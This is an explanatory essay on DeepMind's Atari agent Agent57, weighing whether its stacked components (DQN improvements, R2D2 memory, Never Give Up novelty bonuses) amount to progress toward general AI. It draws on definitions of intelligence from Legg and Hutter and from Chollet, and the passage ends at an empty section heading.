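# Agent57 and the question whether many combined fixes are progress toward general AI

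## The dispute over Agent57 and what is needed to follow it

Agent57 is a computer program that learns to play video games by trial and error. It uses deep reinforcement learning, which means that it learns from rewards using a neural network. On 31 March 2020, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced it as the first such agent to score above a human baseline on all 57 games of Atari-57, a set of Atari 2600 games that researchers had used for years to compare these agents. The strongest earlier agents, DeepMind's R2D2 and MuZero, had passed the baseline on 52 and 51 games.

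To beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games, DeepMind added components to an older algorithm, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which it had first built in 2012. Nobody disputes this history, which the announcement showed as a family tree running from DQN to Agent57, but readers disagreed about what it meant. Agent57's developers considered it a more general intelligence on these games than any earlier agent, while its critics saw a heap of patches that happened to fit one benchmark. A patch here is a component or setting that repairs one known weakness.

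### The claim and the replies

In *Agent57*, the post that announced the result, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) defined an agent as intelligent if it performs "sufficiently well on a sufficiently wide range of tasks". Games suit this test because they call for varied strategies and come with a ready-made measure of progress, the score. The team treated games as a stepping stone toward systems that learn a broad range of other things, and concluded that it had built "a more generally intelligent agent".

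The team took "sufficiently well" in the definition to mean representative human performance and "sufficiently wide" to mean the 57 games, but did not argue that 57 games for one console are a wide enough range to justify the word "intelligent". In *Agent57*, the technical paper behind the post, the same team (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) made a narrower claim, calling it "the most general Atari 57 agent", which refers only to a fixed set of games. They also wrote that Agent57 relies on a great deal of computation, that MuZero had a much better average score, and that all current algorithms fall far short of the best possible play on some games. Much of the dispute is about the gap between the claim about Atari games and the broader claim about intelligence.

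A critic in the online discussion of the announcement argued the opposite. The critic considered DQN simple and elegant, but thought its successors looked like one band-aid on top of another. Never Give Up, the DeepMind agent that Agent57 directly builds on, was already a complicated mixture of fixes, in the critic's view, and DeepMind had now added a controller on top. The critic compared this to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that engineers made more and more complex to solve one specific problem, and to IBM Watson's 2011 win on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* The critic did credit DeepMind with looking at the hardest games as well as at averages.

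The dispute over Agent57 involves a complaint about taste and a prediction. The complaint is that a system with so many parts is ugly. This settles little, because a system with twenty parts might work on far more problems than a system with one. The prediction is that Agent57's success would not carry over to other problems, and later evidence can support or refute it.

The comparison between Agent57 and expert systems is imperfect. Engineers wrote knowledge of a particular field into expert systems by hand. In *Atari early*, an assessment for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Grace (2020) had the impression that Agent57 contains no game-specific knowledge, though she did not know the technical details well. If she is right, any fitting to Atari came indirectly, through the developers' choice of which weaknesses to fix and which settings to keep.

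Another reader took a position between the two. This reader thought it a real achievement that one architecture could handle easy games, games that need a lot of exploration and games with long-delayed rewards, all without expert demonstrations. But the reader saw Agent57 as DQN after five years of iteration and testing, with some simple default settings replaced by more sophisticated ones and others left alone, rather than as a new rival to DQN. The reader thought a little better of engineering and data as sources of progress afterward, and said the main question was whether the method would work outside the simulator, on problems people care about more than Atari.

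Another participant in the discussion asked how outsiders could tell a better algorithm from more computing power. The question is particularly fair for Agent57, which needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the human baseline on the game *Skiing*, according to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues. That is about 41 years at the console's 60 frames a second.

MIT Technology Review raised a different objection, which it thought readers often missed. Agent57 can learn any of the 57 games, but not all of them at once. Its developers have to train it from scratch for each game, as they do with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that can learn chess, Go or shogi. The name "Agent57" therefore refers to a training method. The published scores average six training runs per game, so they come from 342 separately trained agents, and they give no evidence that an agent trained on *Pong* can play *Skiing*.

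The objection requires a distinction between a general algorithm and a general agent. A general algorithm is one learning procedure, with one set of settings, that developers can train from scratch on each of many tasks. A general agent is one trained system that performs many tasks, including some it was not trained on. Agent57 could qualify only as a general algorithm. This is true whether or not its parts are patches, because even a perfectly simple algorithm would not produce a general agent if developers trained it from scratch on each game. DeepMind blurs the distinction by using the term "an agent" in its definition of intelligence.

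The result also came earlier than many researchers had expected. In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when an AI system could outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The median forecast was a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Grace judged it more likely than not that the task had become feasible by April 2020. Only about 20 people answered each version of the question, so the surprise is weak evidence about forecasters. It also does not favour either reading of Agent57, since a task can be solved early because methods have become more general or because it needed less generality than people had supposed.

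### Reinforcement learning and DQN

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step it receives an observation (in Atari, the picture on the screen), chooses an action (a joystick move) and gets a reward, a number that in these games comes from the score. An episode is one playthrough from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

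The reward for a good move often comes late, so immediate reward is a poor guide to which action to take. The agent therefore learns a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow if it takes a given action in a given situation and then keeps to its policy. Researchers write this as Q(x, a), where x is the observation and a is the action. If Q is accurate, the agent can play well just by taking the action with the highest value.

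The total in question gives less weight to later rewards. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward by γ once for every step that separates it from the present:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Small changes in γ have large effects. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its face value when γ is 0.99, but about 0.90 when γ is 0.9999. Agent57 uses discount factors between these two values. The difference matters in *Skiing*, where the player races downhill through a series of gates. Each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the game gives its only reward at the end of the run. With a low discount factor, that reward has almost no effect on how the agent values its actions at the early gates. Researchers call the problem of matching late rewards to the early actions behind them long-term credit assignment. It also arises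 in *Solaris*, a space combat game.

Setting γ close to 1 for every game does not solve the problem. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran R2D2 with γ fixed at 0.9999, it beat the human baseline on *Skiing*, but learning became very unstable across the full set of games.

The other recurring difficulty is the choice between exploration and exploitation. An agent exploits when it does what has worked so far, and explores when it tries something that may turn out better or worse. Puigdomènech and colleagues compare this to choosing between a favourite dish at the local restaurant and a new one. The simplest way to explore is called epsilon-greedy. The agent takes a random action with a small fixed probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best.

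Random moves are enough to find rewards when rewards are common, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, the player may need hundreds of actions before the first positive reward. Suppose a first reward takes only 20 correct moves in a row and random play gets each one right a quarter of the time. The agent would succeed about once in a trillion attempts (4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²), and until then it would have no reward to learn from.

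DQN joins these ideas to a neural network. The network takes in screen images and puts out a value for each action, and the agent plays epsilon-greedily on those values. Training then moves the estimate for the action it took toward a target made from the reward it received and the network's own estimate for the next situation:

target = r + γ · max Q(x′, a′)

Here x′ is the next observation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Over many repetitions, the effect of a reward spreads backward from the moment it arrives to the moves that led to it. The critic who called DQN elegant had a point, since the agent relies on little more than this update rule and a random exploration rule. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues credit DQN as the first algorithm to reach human-level control on a large number of Atari games. Sigaud, in *Beyond (the) rainbow*, a set of lecture slides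 from Sorbonne University, puts that number at 23 of the 57. DQN would struggle in some games because it explores at random and uses the same fixed γ for every game.

### The games and the human baseline

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets programs play Atari 2600 games. It passes the screen and the score to the agent and the agent's moves to the game. Marc Bellemare and colleagues published it in 2013 as a way to assess general competency, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues repeat the three reasons Bellemare's team gave for using these games. The games are varied enough to support a claim of generality, each is interesting enough to represent situations an agent might face in practice, and independent companies made them, so no experimenter could shape a task to suit a favourite method. Researchers expect an agent to do well on as many games as possible with minimal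 assumptions and no information specific to any one game.

Grace traced where the games came from. The ALE's creators started with 381 titles listed on Wikipedia, narrowed them to 123 by conditions such as having a single-player mode and running in the software, and drew 50 of those at random as a test set. They used five more games as a training set. Grace could not establish where the remaining two of the 57 came from. The random draw supports DeepMind's case, because success on a random sample is some evidence of how a method would do on the console's other games. That support was weaker in 2020 than in 2013, because researchers had spent years keeping whatever raised scores on this particular sample, and an experimenter's preferences can affect the choice of method as well as the choice of task. Grace thought it not very likely that a different draw of games would have called for different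 methods.

Raw scores cannot be compared directly across games, because scores may be in the tens in one game and in the thousands in another. Researchers therefore convert them to human-normalised scores, on which random play is 0% and the human baseline is 100%. An agent that scores halfway between the two gets 50%, and one that beats random play by ten times the human's margin gets 1,000%.

Grace found that the human baseline for at least 49 of the 57 games appears to be the average score of a professional games tester after about two hours of practice on each game. Such a tester is probably better than an average person and worse than a devoted player, although Inverse, an online magazine, reported that Agent57 had exceeded the average person on the hardest games. Grace easily found higher human scores online for a few of the games, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that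 the baseline may underestimate what people can do.

### The tests and their order

The dispute combines several questions that need different evidence. The first to settle is what counts as progress toward general AI. DeepMind and its critic applied different standards, and until one standard is fixed, almost any finding will support one side or the other. The second is what Agent57's parts are and which weakness each one repairs, since "a heap of patches" is a claim about those parts. The third is what the headline score of 57 out of 57 shows. If it means less than it appears to, there is less success to credit to the parts.

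After that, it makes sense to run an ablation, which means removing the parts one at a time to see how far the score falls. An ablation on the same 57 games shows which parts raise the score there, but not whether a part solves a general problem or merely suits these games. The next step is therefore to look for benchmark-specific tuning, meaning design choices that raise the score on a known set of tasks but do not help on others. The history of the design can give reason to suspect tuning, and changing the games tests for it directly.

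The last test is whether other researchers kept the parts and used them on problems that Agent57's developers did not have in mind. It comes last because it takes years, and more than six have passed for Agent57. In 2025 and 2026, developers have added software around language models for memory, tools and repeated attempts, which draws the same complaint about piled-up fixes. The same tests apply to that software in the same order, but the record for the last test is much shorter.

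## Decide what would count as progress toward general AI

DeepMind and MIT Technology Review could agree on every fact about Agent57 and still disagree about whether it was progress, because people use "general" in different senses. DeepMind's evidence was about a general algorithm, while MIT Technology Review's objection was about a general agent. The magazine also predicted that the success would not carry over to other problems, which is a claim about how well and how quickly a system learns a task nobody prepared it for.

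In people these abilities go together. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't make the same inference about a machine, because an algorithm that can learn any Atari game may need decades of play for each, and a trained system that performs a thousand tasks may be slow to learn one more. Two formal definitions of intelligence make these differences precise, and they lead to different conclusions about Agent57.

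### Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments

DeepMind's definition of intelligence in the Agent57 announcement is close to an older one by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the company, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

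- π is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history of what it has seen, done and received into a next action.
- μ is an environment, meaning a task together with its rewards, such as a game of chess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
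- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so ten more bits reduce it to about a thousandth. Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people would consider 10 the intelligent way to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, even though a longer polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because a different weighting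 could make games as complicated as Atari's count for much more.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the formula with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue has a very high V in chess and a low one almost everywhere else. They compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. The crude learner would play chess very badly, but it has a higher Υ because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

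How we judge Agent57 therefore depends on what we count as the agent. A network that DeepMind has already trained on *Pong* is like Deep Blue. The whole training procedure, starting from an untrained network, is more like the crude learner but far more capable, so it would plausibly score well above any of the trained players it produces.

The 57 games would add almost nothing to that score. If the shortest description of a game took 10,000 bits, its weight would be 2^(−10,000), and 57 such weights still add up to practically zero. The Atari results therefore matter only as evidence about environments that nobody tried, and 57 games for one console are a narrow sample of everything a computer could simulate. The published scores also come from agents that have finished training, whereas V counts reward from the first step. Because the total reward is bounded, no environment can give the same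 reward forever, and a very slow learner may miss most of it.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. A real test would have to sample environments and use a substitute for K, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building one is not straightforward. But under the definition, being "a heap of patches" does not count against an agent, because Legg and Hutter place no limits on how an agent works inside. In response to the objection that a gigantic look-up table of prepared answers could appear intelligent, they wrote that they do not care whether success comes from a clever algorithm or a very inefficient table, as long as it extends over a wide range of environments.

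### Chollet: efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published his definition of intelligence less than five months before the Agent57 announcement. He cares how a system achieved its success. In his terms, skill is how well a system does a task, and intelligence is how efficiently it acquires skill at tasks it did not know in advance. A high score shows only skill, and developers can raise a system's skill in two ways without making it more intelligent.

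Developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in knowledge. If an engineer solves an IQ question and writes the solution into a program, the program will answer correctly, but the intelligence was the engineer's. Developers can also use large amounts of data. Chollet imagines a table that stores game situations with a good action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. A video game can supply unlimited situations, so with enough of them this table could play any video game well, but it still couldn't handle anything outside what it had stored. His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the game *Dota 2* and beat top professionals. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public being able to play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways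 to beat it.

Chollet's full formula averages over a chosen range of tasks and weights each task by how much people value it. Each task contributes, schematically:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the simplest program that does well in the test differs from the simplest one that was best in training. If two systems with the same priors reach the same skill on the same task, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

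Chollet also separates a learning system from the "skill program" it produces. For example, a training algorithm for games is a learning system, and the game-specific network it produces is a skill program. DeepMind's 342 trained players are skill programs in this sense, so only the procedure that made them could be intelligent. DeepMind tested each player on the game it had trained on. If the simplest program that plays best in training also plays well in the test, generalisation difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence, however high the score. Chollet had already objected that developers know all the tasks in the Arcade Learning Environment and similar suites beforehand and can prepare for them, so adding tasks measures more skills without measuring intelligence.

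The amount of practice supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. If the human tester practised *Skiing* for the usual two hours, that is 432,000 frames, and Agent57's 78 billion were about 180,000 times as many. But the tester already knew what a slope and an obstacle are, and Chollet would count that knowledge in the denominator. Frames that contain no new information for the agent also don't count as experience, so the ratio doesn't measure the gap in intelligence. Still, a final score leaves out this comparison, which would be the main thing to report if the claim were about efficiency.

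Chollet does not claim that this is the only correct definition, and he grants that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet also proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), made up of grid puzzles whose evaluation tasks are meant to be new to the system and to its developers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition built so closely around one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The warning is fair, but it supports testing on several kinds of new task, not on familiar ones.

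Each sense of "general" calls for different evidence. To show a more general algorithm, DeepMind would need to run Agent57 with unchanged settings on tasks outside the 57. To show a more general agent, it would need a single trained system that plays many games. To show greater efficiency, it would need to find that Agent57 requires less practice on a new game than earlier agents did.

### One idea, a few, or very many

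The critic's complaint about band-aids depends on how a generally intelligent system is structured, which neither definition specifies. If intelligence is a large collection of parts, adding parts may be the right way to build it.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held such a view. As Chollet describes it, *The Society of Mind* (1986) pictures the mind as a wide collection of specialised, fairly static programs that together amount to intelligence. If this view is right, progress will come from adding more such programs, and no single one will explain the rest. Agent57 does not fit this picture well, because its components all serve one procedure for learning from reward rather than specialising in different kinds of work. The 57 trained game players are closer to Minsky's specialists, but nothing connects them, so they cannot combine to do something that none of them can do alone. Chollet thinks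 that Minsky's picture is probably wrong, and that the opposite picture, the mind as a blank slate, probably is too. Early researchers who wrote human skills into rules and databases got programs that could do the tasks but were not intelligent.

The economist Robin Hanson also expects many parts, but his argument is about research. He argued in 1998 that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this is far from true, he concluded that many little insights must matter, and that they take years to pick up. The argument has a gap, because a few ideas could account for most progress and still take years of practice to apply. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity* (1998), citing a finding from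 biology that the mutations behind an adaptation fit an exponential curve, which challenged the theory that evolution works through many tiny changes. The analogy doesn't fully support either side. If effects follow an exponential distribution, the largest tenth of them account for about a third of the total, so big steps matter a lot, but smaller ones still contribute most of the total.

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2008. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they mainly discussed whether an AI might improve very suddenly, along with the future of general AI and self-improvement. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson said the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky's argument depends on there being a few large insights, while Hanson expects many small ones.

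If a few deep ideas are missing, each patch covers a failure that the right idea would have prevented, and every new benchmark will require more patches until one idea makes many of them unnecessary. If Hanson is right, progress normally consists of patches. Other researchers will probably adopt the useful ones and keep them, and no later idea will probably replace them all. Hanson's view still does not make Agent57's record impressive in itself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that even an insect's intelligence is largely an ability to do many small things robustly in complicated environments, and a fixed set of 57 games tests little of that ability.

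The evidence on whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right is mixed. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of the debate's predictions, thought Yudkowsky was right that developers mostly retrain AI systems and reuse little. The commenter thought Hanson was right that human-made content is important, since the most useful systems learn heavily by imitating human experts. But they added that game-playing AI had so far been an exception. Agent57 supports Yudkowsky on both points because it starts from scratch on every game and uses no expert demonstrations. If games are the exception, though, Agent57 is weak evidence about other kinds of AI.

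The same disagreement came up in a 2025 online exchange about how soon general AI might arrive. One participant thought that software for generating three-dimensional scenes, much as people do when they remember or imagine, could be one of the few pieces still missing. The other replied that adding such a module would be like writing image filters by hand, and that the human ability probably grows out of something more general. They conceded that the more hand-engineered system may well win first on a narrow task. If so, we can't use Agent57's record to decide between the two views, because a heavily engineered system could be the first to beat 57 known games whether or not general intelligence rests on a few deep ideas.

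### Sutton: what the parts contain

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, cares less about how many parts a system has than about what developers put into them. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a field into their systems, which helps at first but later stops helping and even gets in the way. He credited the breakthroughs to search and learning, general methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

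Sutton's argument implies that some patches in a system of patches will last and others will not. A bonus written for the rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* would rely on the designers' own knowledge, and it should become less useful as other agents learn to explore. A controller that learns from experience how far ahead to look has better prospects, because it replaces a choice that developers used to make by hand. One critic objected to DeepMind putting a controller on top of everything else, but that may be the component Sutton would object to least.

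Sutton's lesson does not mean that the simplest system wins. He says himself that modern vision systems still have some built-in assumptions. DeepMind's MuZero learned the rules of its games, but its developers programmed the search procedure it used to plan.

Sutton and Chollet also disagree about what developers should build into a system. Chollet wants them to include the basic knowledge about objects, agents, small numbers and space that people seem to be born with. Sutton warns against building in simple ideas about objects, agents and space, because the real world is endlessly complicated and a system should discover such things itself. They would also judge Agent57's 78 billion frames of practice differently. Chollet would consider the resulting skill weak evidence of intelligence, while Sutton would value a method that turns more computation into better play, because that property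 has mattered most in the past. Both could be right, since Sutton is predicting which methods will succeed and Chollet is explaining what their success would show about intelligence.

### Four marks of a core insight

In this dispute, a core insight is the opposite of a patch. It is an idea that explains or replaces several patches and keeps working on tasks it was not designed for. Four signs help show whether a component contains one.

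1. It replaces several other components. Developers can take the older ones out and the system does as well or better.
2. It works on tasks it was not made for, preferably ones that other people chose after its authors had finished.
3. It gains from more computation. The system's advantage over a version without the component holds or grows as training gets longer.
4. It comes with an explanation of why it works, and the explanation predicts where it will help and where it will not.

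Convolution has all four. It makes a neural network apply the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. Sutton reports that earlier vision researchers searched for edges, cylinder-like shapes and hand-designed features. Modern networks use none of these, only convolution and a few related assumptions, and perform much better with far more computation. DeepMind used convolution in DQN to read Atari screens, a use convolution's inventors did not have in mind. Convolution works because an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. This explanation correctly predicts that convolution will help little on a table of numbers whose columns could be in any order.

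At the other extreme, a chess program's library of prepared opening moves makes the program stronger at chess but doesn't help it play Go. As the program's search gets deeper, it can find more of those moves itself, so the library helps less.

Many cases fall in between. DeepMind turned AlphaGo, its first champion Go program, into AlphaZero by merging two networks into one and dropping the human game records and the random trial games that AlphaGo had used to judge positions. AlphaZero was stronger and could also learn chess and shogi, so it clearly had the first mark. Whether it had the second was less certain, since in 2019 Chollet knew of no use for either program outside board games.

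The second mark should count most, because it matters on every view of what intelligence is made of. Even Hanson's little insights are just benchmark-specific tuning unless they are useful somewhere new. The first mark matters less if Minsky or Hanson is right, since many useful parts would then never replace anything, and developers can fake it by packaging five components together and counting them as one. The third proves little by itself, because Chollet's look-up table also improves with more computation, as long as there are more game situations to store.

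The fourth mark is easy to fake with a plausible story, so the explanation has to predict something. Legg and Hutter's discussion of the discount factor γ is a good example. An agent with a fixed γ effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 10,000 when it is 0.9999. Whatever horizon developers choose, some task will need a longer one. This argument does not depend on Atari, and it predicts trouble for a fixed γ wherever the tasks are varied enough. A component that adjusts γ therefore addresses a general problem, although it may do so poorly.

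The history of chess gives some support to the objection that people recognise insights only in hindsight. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell thought chess involved planning, several kinds of learning and other general abilities. Deep Blue later won without most of them, and researchers learned little from it about human thought. Many chess researchers made the opposite mistake and dismissed deep search as brute force that would not work as a general strategy. Sutton now counts search as one of the two most important methods in AI.

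But researchers could have checked much of this at the time. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov, the champion whom Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Researchers could have tested this in 1997 by changing the rules. Developers can likewise remove older components, vary the amount of training and write down what their explanation predicts before they run the experiment. The only thing they cannot know at release is whether other researchers will find new uses for a component years later.

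If the marks of progress are chosen by looking at famous successes, those successes will have them, so a fair test must include ideas that researchers tried and abandoned. Any verdict should also state the date it applies to. If nobody had tried one of Agent57's components on other problems by the end of 2020, it was unknown then whether the component had the second mark. That is a much weaker finding than finding that researchers had tried it elsewhere and given it up.

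## List the parts and the weakness each one answers

The four marks of a core insight apply to single components, and Agent57 has more than a dozen. Most of these components are older than Agent57. Researchers first improved DQN. DeepMind then built R2D2 on the improved version, Never Give Up on R2D2, and Agent57 on Never Give Up. Each agent kept nearly everything from the previous one and added parts to fix that agent's failures.

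### From DQN to R2D2

Three early changes made DQN more stable and less wasteful. One of them, Double DQN, corrects a bias in the update rule. DQN's target uses the maximum of the network's own estimates, which tends to be too high because the estimates are noisy. If all 18 actions available to an Atari agent were worth zero, and each estimate were independently as likely to be too high as too low, the maximum would be above zero in all but about one in 262,000 cases (2¹⁸). Double DQN chooses the action with one network and values it with another, so an overestimate that affects the choice does not go straight into the target.

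The other two changes are prioritised replay and the dueling architecture. DQN stores its past experience and learns from random samples of it. Prioritised replay makes the agent learn more often from moments where its prediction was badly wrong. The dueling architecture estimates how good a situation is separately from how much each action adds, which helps in the many moments when the choice of action hardly matters.

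An agent that plays one copy of a game collects experience slowly, so researchers next spread the work over many computers. In Agent57, 256 programs called actors play separate copies of the game and send their experience to a shared store, while a single learner trains the network and sends updated versions back. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that each actor plays about 260 steps per second, which comes to about 66,000 in total. The actors also take random actions at different rates, from 40% of the time to about once in 3,800 moves, so researchers don't have to find a single rate, called epsilon, that suits every game.

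R2D2 added memory because one screen often leaves out something the agent needs, such as what was in the room it just left. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier observations from each step to the next. Memory makes replay harder, because the agent has to store whole stretches of play along with the summary it held when each stretch began. By the time the learner replays a stretch, the network has changed, and the old summary may no longer fit it. Kapturowski's team found by experiment how best to train despite this mismatch. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on Atari-57 with a single set of settings.

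R2D2 also compresses large values before the network learns them, because scores run from tens in some games to hundreds of thousands in others:

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.001z

This turns a value of 100 into about 9 and a value of 10,000 into about 109, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to about twelvefold.

Never Give Up and Agent57 replaced part of R2D2's learning rule with a method called Retrace. R2D2 learns from the rewards over several steps, which can mislead it when an actor makes some of the moves only to explore. If an actor plays two good moves and then walks off a ledge at random, losing the life doesn't mean the first two moves were bad. Retrace stops counting what happens after a move that the policy being trained would not have made.

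### Never Give Up: a bonus for novelty

R2D2 still explored by making random moves, which almost never reach the first reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Pitfall*. Researchers had already tried to solve this with an intrinsic reward, a bonus the agent gives itself for reaching situations new to it. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out that such bonuses fade permanently. Once a room is familiar, the agent has no reason to go back to it, even if it has never tried one of the doors. When everything within reach is familiar, the agent returns to random moves. Developers therefore had to match how fast the bonus faded to how fast the agent learned. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the agent must be able to leave the first room reliably by the time that room stops being new.

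Never Give Up avoids this with a form of novelty that starts afresh in every episode. At the start of an episode, the agent's episodic memory is empty. At each step, the agent turns the screen into a short list of numbers, called features, compares them with the features already in memory, and then stores them. The bonus depends on how closely the ten most similar entries match the new one:

r_episodic = 1 / √(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀)

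Each s is a similarity, close to 1 for a near-copy and close to 0 for something very different. (A small constant, left out here, prevents division by zero.) The bonus is about 0.5 for a situation with four near-copies in memory, about 0.32 for one with ten, and much larger for one unlike anything in memory. The agent therefore gets the largest total bonus by visiting as many different situations as it can in one episode, and it can collect the bonuses again in the next.

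The bonus depends on how the agent judges whether two screens are different. On a busy street, passers-by and cars change the view all the time, so an agent that compared raw pictures could collect bonuses by standing still. To prevent this, the team trained the features the agent compares on a side task, in which a network is given two successive screens and predicts which action the agent took between them. The position of the agent's own character helps a great deal with this task, but passers-by don't, so representing them does little to improve the network's predictions.

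The team tested this idea outside Atari, in randomly generated mazes of 21 by 21 squares whose walls changed colour at every step. The only reward was the bonus. An agent with trained features learned to follow each branch as far as it could before turning back to look for another. A version with untrained features learned to avoid hitting the walls, which ended the episode, but did not explore, because stepping back and forth between two squares already produced an endless supply of new colour patterns. The result suggests that the idea does not depend on Atari screens, although the team changed several settings for the maze, including the weight of the bonus.

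The learned features still miss things that matter. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, opening a door uses up a key and immediately earns 300 points, but the player needs to keep two keys for the doors at the end of the level. The team gave one version of the agent hand-made features that included the number of keys, and cleared its memory only after every third episode. It tried a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes. The agent with learned features did not, presumably because a key in the inventory reveals little about which action the agent has just taken.

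### Lifelong novelty and the full bonus

An agent that forgets everything between episodes finds the first room as interesting on its ten-thousandth visit as on its first. Never Give Up therefore adds a slower signal, called random network distillation. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. It predicts well for screens it has seen many times and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error measures how new a screen is over the whole of training. The agent rescales the error into a factor α:

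α = 1 + (error − average error) / standard deviation of the error

It then multiplies the episodic bonus by α, but only within limits:

r_i = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Suppose the episodic bonus is 0.3, roughly what a situation earns when the agent has seen ten near-copies of it in this episode.

- If the screen is familiar from earlier episodes and α is 0.4, the lower limit replaces α with 1, and the bonus stays at 0.3.
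- If the error is one standard deviation above average, α is 2, and the bonus doubles to 0.6.
- If the screen is so unusual that α is 8, the upper limit replaces it with 5, and the bonus is 1.5.

The lower limit, which gives the agent its name, means that lifelong novelty can raise the episodic bonus but never cancel it. Without this limit, the bonus for the familiar screen would be 0.12, and bonuses could fade over training as they did in earlier agents. The upper limit was added because training on *Montezuma's Revenge* became unstable without one.

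Lifelong novelty can also be misleading. It helps a great deal in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the agent learned more slowly with it in *Pitfall*. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest several reasons. Many rooms in *Pitfall* look alike, so entering a new room may bring little novelty reward. The screen shows a running timer, which makes the same room look new at every moment. And agents that seek this kind of novelty tend to linger near dangerous objects, which *Pitfall* has in every room.

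### One network, 32 policies

The agent adds its bonus to the reward from the game:

r = r_e + βr_i

Here r_e is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the score, and β sets how much novelty counts. If β is 0.3, the three bonuses in the example add 0.09, 0.18 and 0.45 to the reward for that step.

Because the bonus never fades, an agent trained on this mixture will always play partly to explore. Never Give Up therefore learns 32 policies at once, with values of β from 0 to 0.3. They share one network, which takes the policy's number as an extra input. To play for score alone, the agent uses the policy whose β is 0. That policy still benefits from the others, because the shared network has learned about rooms that an agent trained only for score would never have reached. On *Pitfall* the trained agent visited 46 rooms in an average episode and crossed 14 of them before its first reward.

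The team used a series of policies rather than just one for exploring and one for scoring, because those two can behave very differently and small steps between them make training more efficient. The steps are uneven. By the published formula, 23 of the 32 novelty weights lie within about 0.01 of one end of the range or the other, so most of the policies either almost ignore novelty or give it close to the maximum weight.

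Each policy also has its own discount factor, from 0.997 for the policy that uses only the game's reward down to 0.99 for the one that gives the exploration bonus the most weight. The more exploratory policies can use a shorter horizon because they receive a bonus at nearly every step, while the game's reward may be many steps away.

Never Give Up scored above the human baseline on 51 games. Its failures came from three weaknesses in its design. The single network could not learn some pairs of policies together, the agent gave all 32 policies an equal share of play, useful or not, and it still could not handle very late rewards. DeepMind addressed all three in Agent57.

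### Separate values for score and novelty

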